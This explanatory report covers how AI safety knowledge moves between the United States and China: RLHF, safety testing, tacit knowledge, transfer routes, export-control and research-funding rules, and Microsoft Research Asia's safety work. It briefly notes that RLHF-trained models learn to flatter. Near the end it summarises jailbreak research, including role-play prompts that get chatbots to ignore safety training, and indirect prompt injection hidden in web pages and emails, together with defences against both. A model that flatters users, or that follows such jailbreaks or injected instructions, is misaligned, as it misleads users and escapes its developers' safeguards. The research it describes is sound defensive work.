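# How AI safety knowledge moves between rival states, and whether restricting it makes AI safer

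## What is AI safety knowledge, and how does it cross borders between rivals?

AI safety knowledge is what people know about stopping AI systems from causing harm. Part of it is science, such as a training method that makes a chatbot refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Part is closer to craft, such as how to test a new model for dangerous abilities or keep thieves from copying it off a company's servers. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, both produce and need this knowledge. They are also military rivals, so its movement between them is controversial.

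The Quincy Institute's *U.S.-China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads* describes the late twentieth century to the mid-2010s as a period of "scientific globalism", when researchers worked together regardless of relations between their governments, and the United States benefited by attracting the most talented students. Export controls and research-security rules have since restricted some of this collaboration, though academics in particular still cooperate a great deal.

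### The kinds of knowledge

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) defines technical AI safety as research and development in computer science, engineering, mathematics and similar subjects that aims to make AI systems safer. Five kinds of knowledge matter most for this report.

Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as the main approach to fine-tuning AI models. RLHF typically has three steps. First, developers train a language model on good answers people have written. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to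 score answers in a way that predicts those choices. If two answers score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), so equal scores mean a 50 percent chance and a two-point lead means about 88 percent. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and developers train the language model to get higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

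RLHF works well enough to have become standard, but people sometimes reward flattery, and models then learn to flatter. RLHF also makes models more useful in general. Bucknall and colleagues cite it as their example of a capability externality, an improvement in a system's abilities that is a side effect of safety work.

Evaluations of dangerous abilities test whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. Some are fixed sets of questions, while others are red-teaming exercises, in which testers act as attackers and adapt to what they find. Companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on the results.

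Safeguards against misuse include filtering out harmful requests and replies, monitoring user accounts, and removing hazardous material from training data. Each sometimes fails, so developers combine several.

Security know-how protects a model's weights, the numbers that it acquires in training. Whoever copies the weights has the model.

Risk-management procedures set out who decides what, and when. Many use if-then rules. For example, if a model is found to be able to help novices build a weapon, the company tightens security and monitoring before going further. Twelve companies published or updated such procedures in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and 17 Chinese companies made safety pledges in December 2024.

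Some of these kinds of knowledge are easier to share than others. Companies write their risk-management procedures for outsiders to read. Bucknall and colleagues think that rivals could develop common standards for securing model weights, but that each company has to keep its actual defences secret. Tests for weapons-related abilities are hard to share because a good test may contain information that a government would rather not give to anyone.

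### What a paper carries and what stays behind

A published paper carries explicit knowledge, which is what its authors could and did write down. Tacit knowledge, the skill people pick up by working with others, doesn't travel with the paper.

The gap can be wide even for a well-documented method. In 2020 OpenAI published a study that used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. A team from the AI company Hugging Face, the Montreal institute Mila and the Chinese company NetEase later set out to reproduce it. Their paper, *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), lists more than 20 implementation details. (PPO is the algorithm used in the last training step.) Some are easy to state but also easy to miss. For example, programmers commonly use the same marker for the end of an answer and for the blank padding that follows. Training then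 ignores both, and the model often keeps writing without stopping. The 2020 paper also misprints the formula for the reward model's starting values, so a reader has to find the correct one in OpenAI's code.

An engineer who had run such training at OpenAI would presumably have known most of this without looking it up. Outsiders had to find it in the code or by trial and error, until Huang and colleagues wrote it all down and released their own code. Since then, anyone in China or the United States has been able to read it. Tacit knowledge can therefore become explicit if somebody documents it, though here the first open reproduction came more than three years after the original.

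Safety tests have the same gap. One example is AILuminate, a test for chatbots that the industry consortium MLCommons built with Singapore's AI Verify Foundation. The paper *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) explains much of how the test works. It defines 12 categories of hazard, from violent crime to unsafe medical or legal advice, and gives sample prompts (the requests that a tester sends to the chatbot). The chatbot gets one prompt at a time, a group of specially trained language models judges whether each reply breaks the rules, and people check a small share of those verdicts. The results become grades on a five-step scale from Poor to Excellent. The paper also acknowledges weak points, including that the automatic judges are sometimes uncertain and that the test does not cover longer conversations.

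A laboratory in Shanghai could build a similar test from that description, but it could not run the same one. The testers keep some prompts hidden because a developer who saw them all could train a model to pass. Papers of this kind also rarely record failures, such as uninformative prompts or a scoring rule that two reviewers interpreted in opposite ways. Nor can a written standard settle every borderline reply, such as when a chatbot declines to explain how to make a poison but names the key ingredient. A team develops judgment about such replies by arguing over a few hundred of them, and readers don't gain that judgment from the paper.

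*AILuminate* began with English, while *Beyond English and Evasion* (2026) introduces a Chinese-language test with 1,544 annotated prompts. The test scores a model on whether it correctly refuses, steers the user to proper help, or answers. The paper's central claim is that safety training in English does not carry over to disguised requests in Chinese. If this is right, American developers can learn from Chinese ones as well as the reverse. Authors sometimes withhold material on purpose, and this paper omits the full text of two of its sample prompts to prevent misuse and restricts use of the dataset.

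Better reporting would close part of the gap. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call for every evaluation report to document the system version, setting, task, success criteria and elicitation procedure, meaning how the testers tried to draw the ability out. Elicitation matters a great deal in tests for dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues point out in the International AI Safety Report that red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they have, how many rounds of attack they make and which tools the model can use. A team that finds nothing has therefore not shown that the risk is low. A foreign laboratory that receives only the verdict "no dangerous ability found" cannot tell how thoroughly the team searched.

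### The routes

In a survey for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, CSET (2019), Hannas and Chang counted a dozen ways China gains access to foreign technology, including research centres abroad, company buyouts, joint research and talent-recruitment programmes. AI safety knowledge crosses borders mainly by six routes.

| Route | What it carries best | Who can close it |
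|---|---|---|
| Company laboratory abroad | Tacit skill, which local staff learn from daily work with the parent company | The parent company, its home government or the host government |
| Joint university institute | Research training and long joint projects | Either university, its funders or either government |
| Publication and conference | Explicit methods, test designs and results | Authors and their employers, before publication; governments, by refusing visas to conference guests |
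| Open-weight model | A working system that anyone can download, study and alter, with its safety training included | The developer, before release; nobody afterwards |
| Migrating researcher | Tacit skill, judgement and personal contacts | Governments, through visa and travel rules |
| Official exchange | Shared definitions, risk-management procedures and warnings of incidents | Either government, at any time |

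The table is a simplification, because one institution can feed several routes. A company laboratory such as Microsoft Research Asia also publishes papers, and its staff change jobs. Roughly speaking, though, tacit skill moves mostly with people. A government can stop people at its border, but it has far less power over a paper or a set of weights that is already online.

Fewer Chinese AI researchers have left the United States than the alarm about it might suggest. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) used a sample of 675 researchers with papers at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. Of these, 100 had earned their first degree in China and were working at American institutions. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions, ten had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were in other countries. The sample leaves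 out everyone who never came to the United States, a group that Sheehan and Zhuang suspect is growing, and it covers AI researchers in general rather than safety specialists.

The ten who left for China had more influence than their number suggests. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot AI in China in 2023. Moonshot releases its Kimi models with open weights. Many American startups now build on Kimi and other Chinese models, so what Yang learned at Carnegie Mellon has, in a sense, returned to the United States.

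Official exchange is the most limited of the six. The American and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Semi-official meetings are more active. A May 2026 meeting with participants from 13 countries produced the Singapore Consensus, whose contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), led by two Chinese researchers and one from Cambridge, assessed how ready 24 countries are to manage AI risks. It found that fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and that the exchange of risk information across borders was a particular weakness.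 The report excludes military AI, the main worry of people who favour restriction.

### The dispute

The case for keeping the routes open is based on self-interest. A public good is something that nobody can stop others from using, and one person's use of it leaves no less for everyone else. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to protection from AI disasters. A company that invests in safety pays the whole cost but gets only part of the benefit, so companies and countries are tempted to wait for someone else to pay, and the world ends up with too little protection. Countries can increase that protection at little expense by sharing what they have already learned.

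On this view, it matters little that the recipient is a rival, because an accident or misuse that starts in one country can do harm in any other. Bengio and colleagues compare the situation to that of Boeing and Airbus, which compete on aircraft but cooperate on safety information and standards. They add that a few notorious incidents anywhere could turn the public against everyone's products. Open-weight models strengthen the argument. The Singapore group estimates that the best of them are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. American firms already run Chinese open-weight models, so a flaw in a Chinese developer's safeguards is also a problem for the United States.

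People who want to restrict these routes can accept all of that and still object that other knowledge moves along them too. People in a laboratory or doctoral programme pass on whatever they know, and no one can limit that to safety. Someone who can stabilise an RLHF run to make a model harmless can use the same skill to make it more capable. Blomquist and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to sharing, call this problem "safety-capability entanglement" and concede that it creates a conflict between sharing safety advances and limiting militarily risky capabilities. Even a pure safety gain may help an army, since a system that reliably follows orders is more useful to commanders.

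There is evidence that open channels have carried militarily useful work. The Berlin institute MERICS found that many joint European–Chinese AI projects had military or surveillance applications, including target tracking and biometric recognition. But it studied AI research in general, so we can't infer how much safety research in particular would add to a rival's strength. Another worry is that researchers take their knowledge with them when they move. *We Trained China's AI Researchers*, an opinion piece in the Stanford Review, a student publication, claims that researchers trained at American universities and at Microsoft's laboratory in China went to Shenzhen, "bringing the tacit art of doing research with them". Some did, though Sheehan and Zhuang's count suggests that most of the leading ones already working in America stayed.

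Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether safety knowledge can be separated from other AI knowledge, and what closing a route would actually deny the other side. Hannas and Chang, who document China's transfer practices at length, think China's reputation as a copycat is overstated and doubt that any mix of persuasion and penalties would make it give up those practices. Supporters of openness can cite *China and the U.S. produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*, by AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, as a reason to continue collaborating, while supporters of restriction will point out that China gets a share of the extra impact.

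## What do export controls and research rules forbid, and what do they leave open?

US export law has no category for AI safety. Whether an American may share a safety method with someone in China depends mostly on whether the method is public, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Research funding rules can forbid a joint project even if everything in it is public. China also has its own controls, so an exchange that US law allows may still break Chinese law.

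### When technology needs a licence

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) are the main US rules on exports of goods, software and technology that have civilian uses but could also help a foreign military. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them.

According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR apply to almost everything in the United States, to American products anywhere in the world, and to some foreign products that contain American parts or depend on American know-how. A foreign product usually falls under the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of its value. The limit is 10 percent for a few heavily sanctioned countries and zero for some sensitive items. The EAR define "technology" as information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product.

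Most items subject to the EAR can be exported without a licence. Exporters check an item against the Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive items in technical detail. Anything subject to the EAR but not on the list is classified as EAR99 and usually needs no licence. The list includes advanced chips, encryption and some hacking tools. It has no entry for alignment, so code for training a reward model is probably EAR99. Security know-how is more likely to need a licence, because protecting model weights involves encryption and testing a company's defences can involve tools for breaking in.

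The exporter must also check the recipient and the purpose. Even EAR99 software needs a licence if it is going to certain blacklisted organisations or to Chinese military intelligence.

BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, known as a deemed export. A Chinese-born engineer who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. The rule covers source code, which people can read, but not object code, the version that a computer runs. A release can be as informal as a conversation or a look at a screen, according to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*. Naturalised US citizens and US permanent residents are exempt, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. Two Chinese-born colleagues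 may therefore have different rights to see the same file if one has a green card and the other a work visa.

### Why published research is free

All this applies only to information subject to the EAR, and published information is not. Under *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, information counts as published once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it further. Posting it on an open website is enough. So is submitting a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors or journal editors, if the author intends to make it public once accepted. Some encryption software, however, remains controlled even after publication.

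A second exclusion, for fundamental research, protects research before it reaches that stage. Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the EAR do not apply to results that researchers intend to publish and are free to. The exclusion covers science, engineering and mathematics whose results people ordinarily share widely, and it no longer applies if the researchers accept limits on publication for commercial or security reasons. A sponsor may still check a draft for its own confidential information or delay publication briefly to file a patent.

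The policy behind the exclusion is President Reagan's National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued in 1985. American officials had worried earlier in the decade that the Soviet Union was collecting useful science from open universities, and some wanted to restrict access. Under the directive, fundamental research was to stay unrestricted as far as possible, and the government was to classify work if national security required secrecy. The directive allowed restrictions set by statute, so it does not by itself override export law. Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory in California, still cites it when explaining the exclusion to staff, and warns them that they lose the exclusion if they accept a sponsor's veto over publication or limits on the citizenship of the research team.

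Companies can also do fundamental research, according to a Commerce Department brochure hosted by Cal State East Bay, but a result that a company decides to keep to itself falls back under the EAR. A laboratory that publishes its whole method for testing a model's safety is therefore outside export control. If it holds back the most hazardous prompts, it has to check whether it may show them to foreign staff, though the prompts will usually be EAR99 and it may.

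The exclusion also covers only the results of the research. If a company lends a university confidential code for a study, the results may be free to share while the code remains subject to the EAR.

### Blacklisted organisations and personal help

The Entity List names foreign companies, universities and institutes that the US government considers a risk to its security or foreign policy. For many Chinese entries, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the EAR, including EAR99 software, and the Commerce Department normally refuses to grant a licence. In March 2025 the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which a year earlier had helped host a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on catastrophic AI risks. An American can still send the academy a published paper and discuss it with the staff, but would need a licence to send unpublished, proprietary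 test code. The Treasury's separate sanctions lists caused a dispute at the NeurIPS conference in 2026.

Whether the Entity List's restrictions cover a listed company's subsidiaries is not always obvious. In September 2025 BIS extended the licence requirements to any firm at least 50 percent owned by listed organisations, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025) explains. Commerce then suspended the rule for a year from November 2025 during a trade truce with China. That year is now over, so anyone dealing with a listed company's subsidiary would first need to check whether the rule applies again.

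A further rule concerns people's work, whatever technology they use. eCFR's *§ 744.6 Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* forbids Americans to support nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles in various countries, or military intelligence in China, Russia and several other states, without a licence. Support includes any contract, service or job that the person knows may help. The exclusion for published information does not apply here. If an American took a contract to make a Chinese military-intelligence unit's chatbot follow orders more reliably, the work would need a licence even if every method came from a public paper, and BIS would start from a presumption of refusal. (Published information is exempt from a neighbouring set of limits, on help with making advanced chips.)

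Under this rule, "U.S. persons" include anyone physically in the United States. A Chinese student in Boston therefore counts as a foreign person when a colleague shows her controlled code, but as a U.S. person when she takes on outside work.

### Model weights and rented chips

In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration tried to control AI models directly. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the weights of certain advanced closed models to the Commerce Control List, under the code 4E091, but did not restrict open-weight models. The control applied to models trained with 10^26 or more operations, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025). Reaching that threshold would take 29 days on 100,000 chips that each sustained 400 trillion operations a second.

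Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce it (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*). Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the change as a move from broad licensing to more tailored controls.

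The measures that followed were piecemeal and mostly about chips. A January 2026 rule let companies apply, case by case, to sell some advanced chips to China. Under the rule's text in the Federal Register, the buyer must screen out unauthorised remote users, and an outside laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries still need licences for advanced chips, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

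For 18 days in June 2026, the government controlled two models without any published rule. The Commerce Department can privately send a company a letter requiring a licence for a particular transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that such letters usually concern named customers, often Chinese buyers of chip-making equipment. The letter Anthropic received on 12 June required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts that officials had heard researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and reach their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreigners from Americans, so it switched the models off for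 everyone.

A second letter, on 26 June, let selected partners and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. Commerce ended the whole directive on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*.

Mayer Brown doubts that the letter had a sound legal basis. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS did not already have it. A customer with staff in Canada sued on similar grounds. The episode still matters for safety research because much of that research consists of experiments on the newest models. While the directive was in full force, a Chinese, British or Canadian safety researcher at Anthropic could not lawfully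 have used the two models without a licence.

In November 2026 BIS did restrict one kind of remote access, to computing power. In its announcement, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop Chinese users from getting round the chip controls through data centres in third countries. Since 19 November a supplier has needed a licence to provide advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the earlier view that renting out computing power is not an export still applies, but much more narrowly than before.

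The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The limit therefore equals roughly 760 H100s. Many safety experiments need far fewer chips than that, but training a frontier model takes far more.

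The same rule formally deleted the entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Closed weights still appear to be subject to the general EAR rules, so an American company could not simply send them to a firm on the Entity List.

### Rules on research money

Funding rules can stop a collaboration that export law allows. The best-known of these rules is the Wolf Amendment of 2011, which Congress renews in its annual spending laws. It bars NASA and the White House science office from working bilaterally with China unless Congress authorises the work or the agency certifies that it poses no security risk.

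On 29 May 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed a much broader restriction on federal grants. Section 200.220 of the draft would bar anyone from using federal award money to collaborate with a "covered" foreign country or entity. The law firm Dorsey & Whitney says covered entities would include those affiliated with a covered country's military, intelligence or security services, and that the ban would extend to travel and indirect costs, such as a share of a university's administration. The firm sees the proposal as an expansion of the Wolf Amendment. Zhang (2026), in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research*, thinks the two have little in common beyond restricting foreign collaboration.

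| | Wolf Amendment | OMB proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | NASA and the White House science office | Recipients of awards from any federal agency |
| Countries | China | Foreign adversaries, "countries of particular concern", and countries under security-related sanctions or restrictions |
| Type of cooperation | Bilateral only | Bilateral and multilateral |
| Money | Agency spending in general | Grants and cooperative agreements |
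| Exceptions | Congress, or the agency after certifying that there is no security risk | Congress, or a political appointee |

The difference between bilateral and multilateral work matters for AI safety because many of the meetings involve several countries. The Wolf Amendment would not stop NASA from joining a 13-nation workshop that included China. Under the OMB proposal, one Chinese participant could make the workshop off limits to federal award money. Cole Donovan of the advocacy group Stand Up for Science told Zhang that the list of countries could also include allies, because the Biden administration had placed chip export restrictions on 17 EU countries.

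Stand Up for Science also argues that federally funded researchers would lose the fundamental research exclusion under the proposal, since they would have accepted a security restriction. This seems too strong, because under the EAR, government-funded research with specific security controls still qualifies for the exclusion once the researchers have satisfied those controls and are free to publish. A grantee who kept Chinese partners out and published everything would probably keep the exclusion. But university lawyers may still advise against the project because the question is untested.

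OMB wanted the rule to take effect by 1 October 2026. In September Congress barred OMB from issuing or finalising this rule or any similar one until 11 December, and as of 5 December the block remains in place. The American Institute of Biological Sciences, which is campaigning to extend the block, says the National Science Foundation has removed from its draft guidance the provisions that rested only on OMB's proposal. Other agencies are still writing parts of the proposal into their policies, so some of it may take effect even if OMB never finalises the rule.

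The Pentagon has a separate list of foreign research institutions that it considers risky, which it expanded in 2026. Congress required the list in section 1286 of the 2019 defence authorisation act. The Pentagon uses it when deciding on research funding. Listing alone does not create an export licence requirement, though some of the institutions are also on the Entity List. An American professor who works with a listed Chinese university may have to change a proposal or give up the partnership to get Pentagon money.

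### China's controls

Chinese law forbids some technology exports, requires a licence for others, and leaves the rest free, though the parties must register the contract. The government keeps a catalogue of the forbidden technologies and the restricted ones, which need a licence. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, China added several AI technologies to the restricted group, including speech recognition and systems that recommend content to individual users. A company that wants to export a restricted technology needs preliminary approval before it starts substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer.

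These rules cover technical services as well as patents and trade secrets, so a Chinese engineer who teaches a foreign partner how to use a restricted method may be exporting it. China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, also applies when Chinese citizens or organisations supply controlled items to foreigners, much like the American deemed-export rule. As in the United States, the controls have no separate entry for alignment. But a safety method built into a recommendation system could be hard to separate from the restricted technology around it.

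Rules on exporting data are a bigger obstacle in China than in the United States. A Chinese organisation must pass a government security assessment before sending "important data" abroad, which covers data whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Under thresholds that the government relaxed in March 2024, an ordinary organisation also needs an assessment to export the personal information of more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal information, such as medical details, about 10,000 or more. For sensitive information about fewer people, it generally needs a standard contract or a certificate. Data from academic cooperation is exempt if it contains neither personal information nor important data.

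A Shanghai laboratory could normally send a foreign partner 5,000 test prompts that its staff had invented. It would need a contract or certificate to send the same number taken from real conversations in which identifiable users described their illnesses.

China also restricts travel, though fewer details are public. Its exit law lets the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they might endanger national security or interests. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, and other outlets reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand in their passports.

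The case of Manus, which makes AI agents, went further. The company had moved from China to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. China's commerce ministry began to examine whether the sale broke its rules on technology exports and foreign investment. In March 2026, press reports said that the authorities had barred two of the founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. The founders were evidently still subject to Chinese law after the company moved abroad. American deemed-export rules limit what a foreign researcher may learn, whereas an exit ban stops a researcher from travelling abroad at all, even to discuss only public work.

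### One researcher, four exchanges

Suppose an American safety researcher works at a company lab in San Francisco and also holds a federal grant through a part-time university post. She has found a better way to stop chatbots from flattering their users.

Export law is almost entirely clear about publishing research. A researcher who posts a paper on a public website needs no export licence, even if engineers at a company on the Entity List read it the same afternoon. She can also post her code without a licence, unless it includes encryption that is still controlled. Her employer may object, because the exclusion for published work does not release her from her contract.

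Next, she emails unpublished code to a colleague in Beijing. The code is not subject to the EAR if the two are co-authors who intend to publish it, or if it comes from fundamental research that she intends and is free to publish. If it belongs to the company and will stay secret, it is subject to the EAR. It is then probably EAR99, so she would need a licence only if the colleague's institute is on the Entity List or the work is for a forbidden purpose such as military intelligence. The rules are harder to apply when code she might publish one day is mixed with company code she certainly won't publish, because they depend on her intention, and a vague hope of publishing is weak evidence of intention. She would do better to separate the two and post her part first. When the colleague sends code back, Chinese export rules apply to him.

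She also spends six months training a new member of the company's team, a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Export controls don't restrict what she teaches from published papers. A separate exclusion covers teaching in a university's catalogue courses, but not company training. Sharing proprietary source code or technical information with the new colleague counts as a deemed export to China. She would need a licence to share anything that the Commerce Control List restricts for China, such as technology for designing advanced chips, but not for most alignment work.

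The law is less clear about the tacit skill he picks up. A spoken explanation of a controlled process is plainly a release of technology, but a general sense of when a training run is going wrong may not count as "technology", since it isn't tied to any particular controlled product. After June 2026, the company also can't be certain that he is allowed to use its newest model, because Commerce withdrew its letter to Anthropic without settling whether access to a model is an export.

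Finally, she uses the federal grant to attend a joint workshop in Shanghai. As of early December 2026, no general rule forbids this, though she has to follow her agency's conditions. If the grant came from NASA and the workshop were purely American and Chinese, the Wolf Amendment would normally rule it out. The OMB proposal would bar the trip regardless of which agency paid or how many countries took part, unless a political appointee or a specific law allowed it. It would not bar the trip if her university or the company paid instead.

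The source of the money does not affect what she may say in Shanghai. She may speak freely about published work, but describing the company's secret methods in a closed session would be an export, and so would taking its source code there on a laptop. If the organisers hold the next workshop in California, her Chinese colleagues would need American visas and, in some cases, their own government's permission to leave.

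## What has passed through company research labs on rival soil?

Company research labs have carried a lot of AI skill between the United States and China, but much less safety knowledge. The most important is Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998 and still runs. Its staff have worked on making chatbots safer, but most of its influence on China came earlier and had little to do with safety.

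### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Bill Gates picked Kai-Fu Lee, a Taiwanese-born AI researcher, to build Microsoft's research lab in China. The New York Times report *Microsoft Debates What to Do With A.I. Lab in China* (2024) reports that Gates wanted to tap the country's "deep pool of intellectual talent". China hoped to gain too. When Microsoft (1998) announced the lab, it quoted the computer scientist Wang Xuan, who expected foreign companies' research to strengthen China's own and help the country train and keep talented people.

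Both got what they wanted. In 2005 the lab published nine papers at SIGGRAPH, the main computer-graphics conference. Microsoft's *Growing a generation of computer scientists* calls that a record for one institution. Baining Guo, one of the lab's leaders, thought the young people it had trained mattered more.

The lab's best-known paper is *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015). Neural networks process data in layers, and very deep networks had been doing worse than shallower ones, even on the images they had trained on. In one test, a 56-layer network made more errors than a 20-layer one. The Beijing team let each block of layers learn only a correction to its input. If the input is x and the block computes F(x), the output is x + F(x). A block with nothing useful to add can push F(x) towards zero and pass x along unchanged, so extra depth does little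 harm. This let the team train 152-layer networks and win the 2015 ImageNet competition. The system's five best guesses missed the correct label for only 3.57 percent of the images.

"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition", a 2015 paper from Microsoft's research lab in Beijing, popularised a shortcut that adds the input of a group of layers to its output. Language models in the United States and China now use it. The paper was public, so everyone got the method at once, but three of the four researchers who wrote it took their skills to Chinese companies. Sun Jian and Zhang Xiangyu joined Megvii, a facial-recognition company, and Ren Shaoqing co-founded Momenta, a self-driving company. The fourth, Kaiming He, left for Facebook's AI lab in the United States and later MIT. Zhang and Ren had earned their doctorates in programmes that the Microsoft lab ran jointly with Chinese universities.

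Other alumni took senior jobs at Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Dispatch's *Microsoft Issues Warning About Chinese AI That Microsoft Helped Create* names Tang Xiao'ou, who founded the facial-recognition company SenseTime, and Li Shipeng, who went on to lead AI research at the voice-recognition company iFlytek. The US Treasury later sanctioned Megvii and SenseTime. DeepSeek's senior staff also include alumni, according to *Microsoft retreats in China*, a Reuters report carried by The Standard in August 2026. Guo Daya, a core contributor to DeepSeek's R1 model, did a doctorate run jointly by the lab and Sun Yat-sen University.

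Accounts of the lab's size range from 200 people to 800, mainly because they count different groups. According to Microsoft (2008), it started with a dozen employees and had 350 by 2008, plus as many interns, for a total of 700. In 2023 it had somewhat more than 300 scientists and engineers in Beijing and Shanghai, and the New York Times put it at 200 people in January 2024, so the best estimate of its permanent staff in those years is 200 to 300. The figure of 700 to 800 in news reports from 2024 is the number of Microsoft engineers in China who received relocation offers, most of whom worked in other divisions. Microsoft's whole research and development group in the region had about 6,000 people.

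### Safety research in Beijing

Until about 2022 Microsoft Research Asia, like most other labs, did little that people would now call AI alignment. Since then a group under Xing Xie has worked on what it calls "societal AI", the study of how AI affects society and how to align it with human values. The lab's *About us* page lists "AI and society" among its five central areas.

Some of this work concerns which values a model ought to have. *Value FULCRA* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) argues that developers usually define good behaviour as a list of risks to avoid, such as bias or leaks of private data, and that any such list will miss something. The paper instead scores 5,000 answers on the basic human values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz identified across cultures, including security, benevolence and power. A developer can use these scores to train a model towards a chosen set of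 values, and a Chinese developer might choose a different set from an American one.

*DeNEVIL* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2023), which the lab wrote with researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai, tests values less directly. A model that correctly labels theft as wrong may still write a story in which the hero solves a problem by stealing. The team therefore built a program that writes the opening of a scene, lets the model continue it, and keeps revising the opening to draw out a violation. The program produced 2,397 prompts, and most of the models the team tested violated values they could state.

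The lab's most practical safety paper is probably *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023). A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to ignore its safety training, for instance by telling it to play a character with no rules. The defence adds text before and after each user's message reminding ChatGPT to answer responsibly, and it requires no retraining. In the team's tests, this cut the jailbreak success rate from 67 percent to 19 percent. An attacker who knew about the reminder could presumably write prompts that get past it, so it is only a first layer of defence.

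The authors worked at the Beijing lab, Sony AI, Tsinghua University, the University of Science and Technology of China (USTC) and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Researchers employed by an American company in Beijing thus helped find and publish a way to protect ChatGPT, an American product that OpenAI does not offer in China. In this case at least, the safety knowledge moved from China to the United States.

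Microsoft's American staff were directly involved in a follow-up project, *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Xie and colleagues, 2023). Its co-authors included Emre Kiciman of Microsoft Research in Redmond and Guangzhong Sun, a professor at USTC. The paper deals with malicious instructions hidden in a web page or email that a model reads on a user's behalf. Every model in the study was vulnerable, which the team traced partly to models' failure to tell information from instructions. Retraining a model to recognise where outside text begins and ends brought successful attacks close to zero.

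All of this is public. It is much harder to find out what the co-authors learned from one another, such as which defences the team tried and dropped. The students from USTC and Fudan and the Microsoft staff in Redmond must have picked up some of this knowledge, but nobody seems to have studied it.

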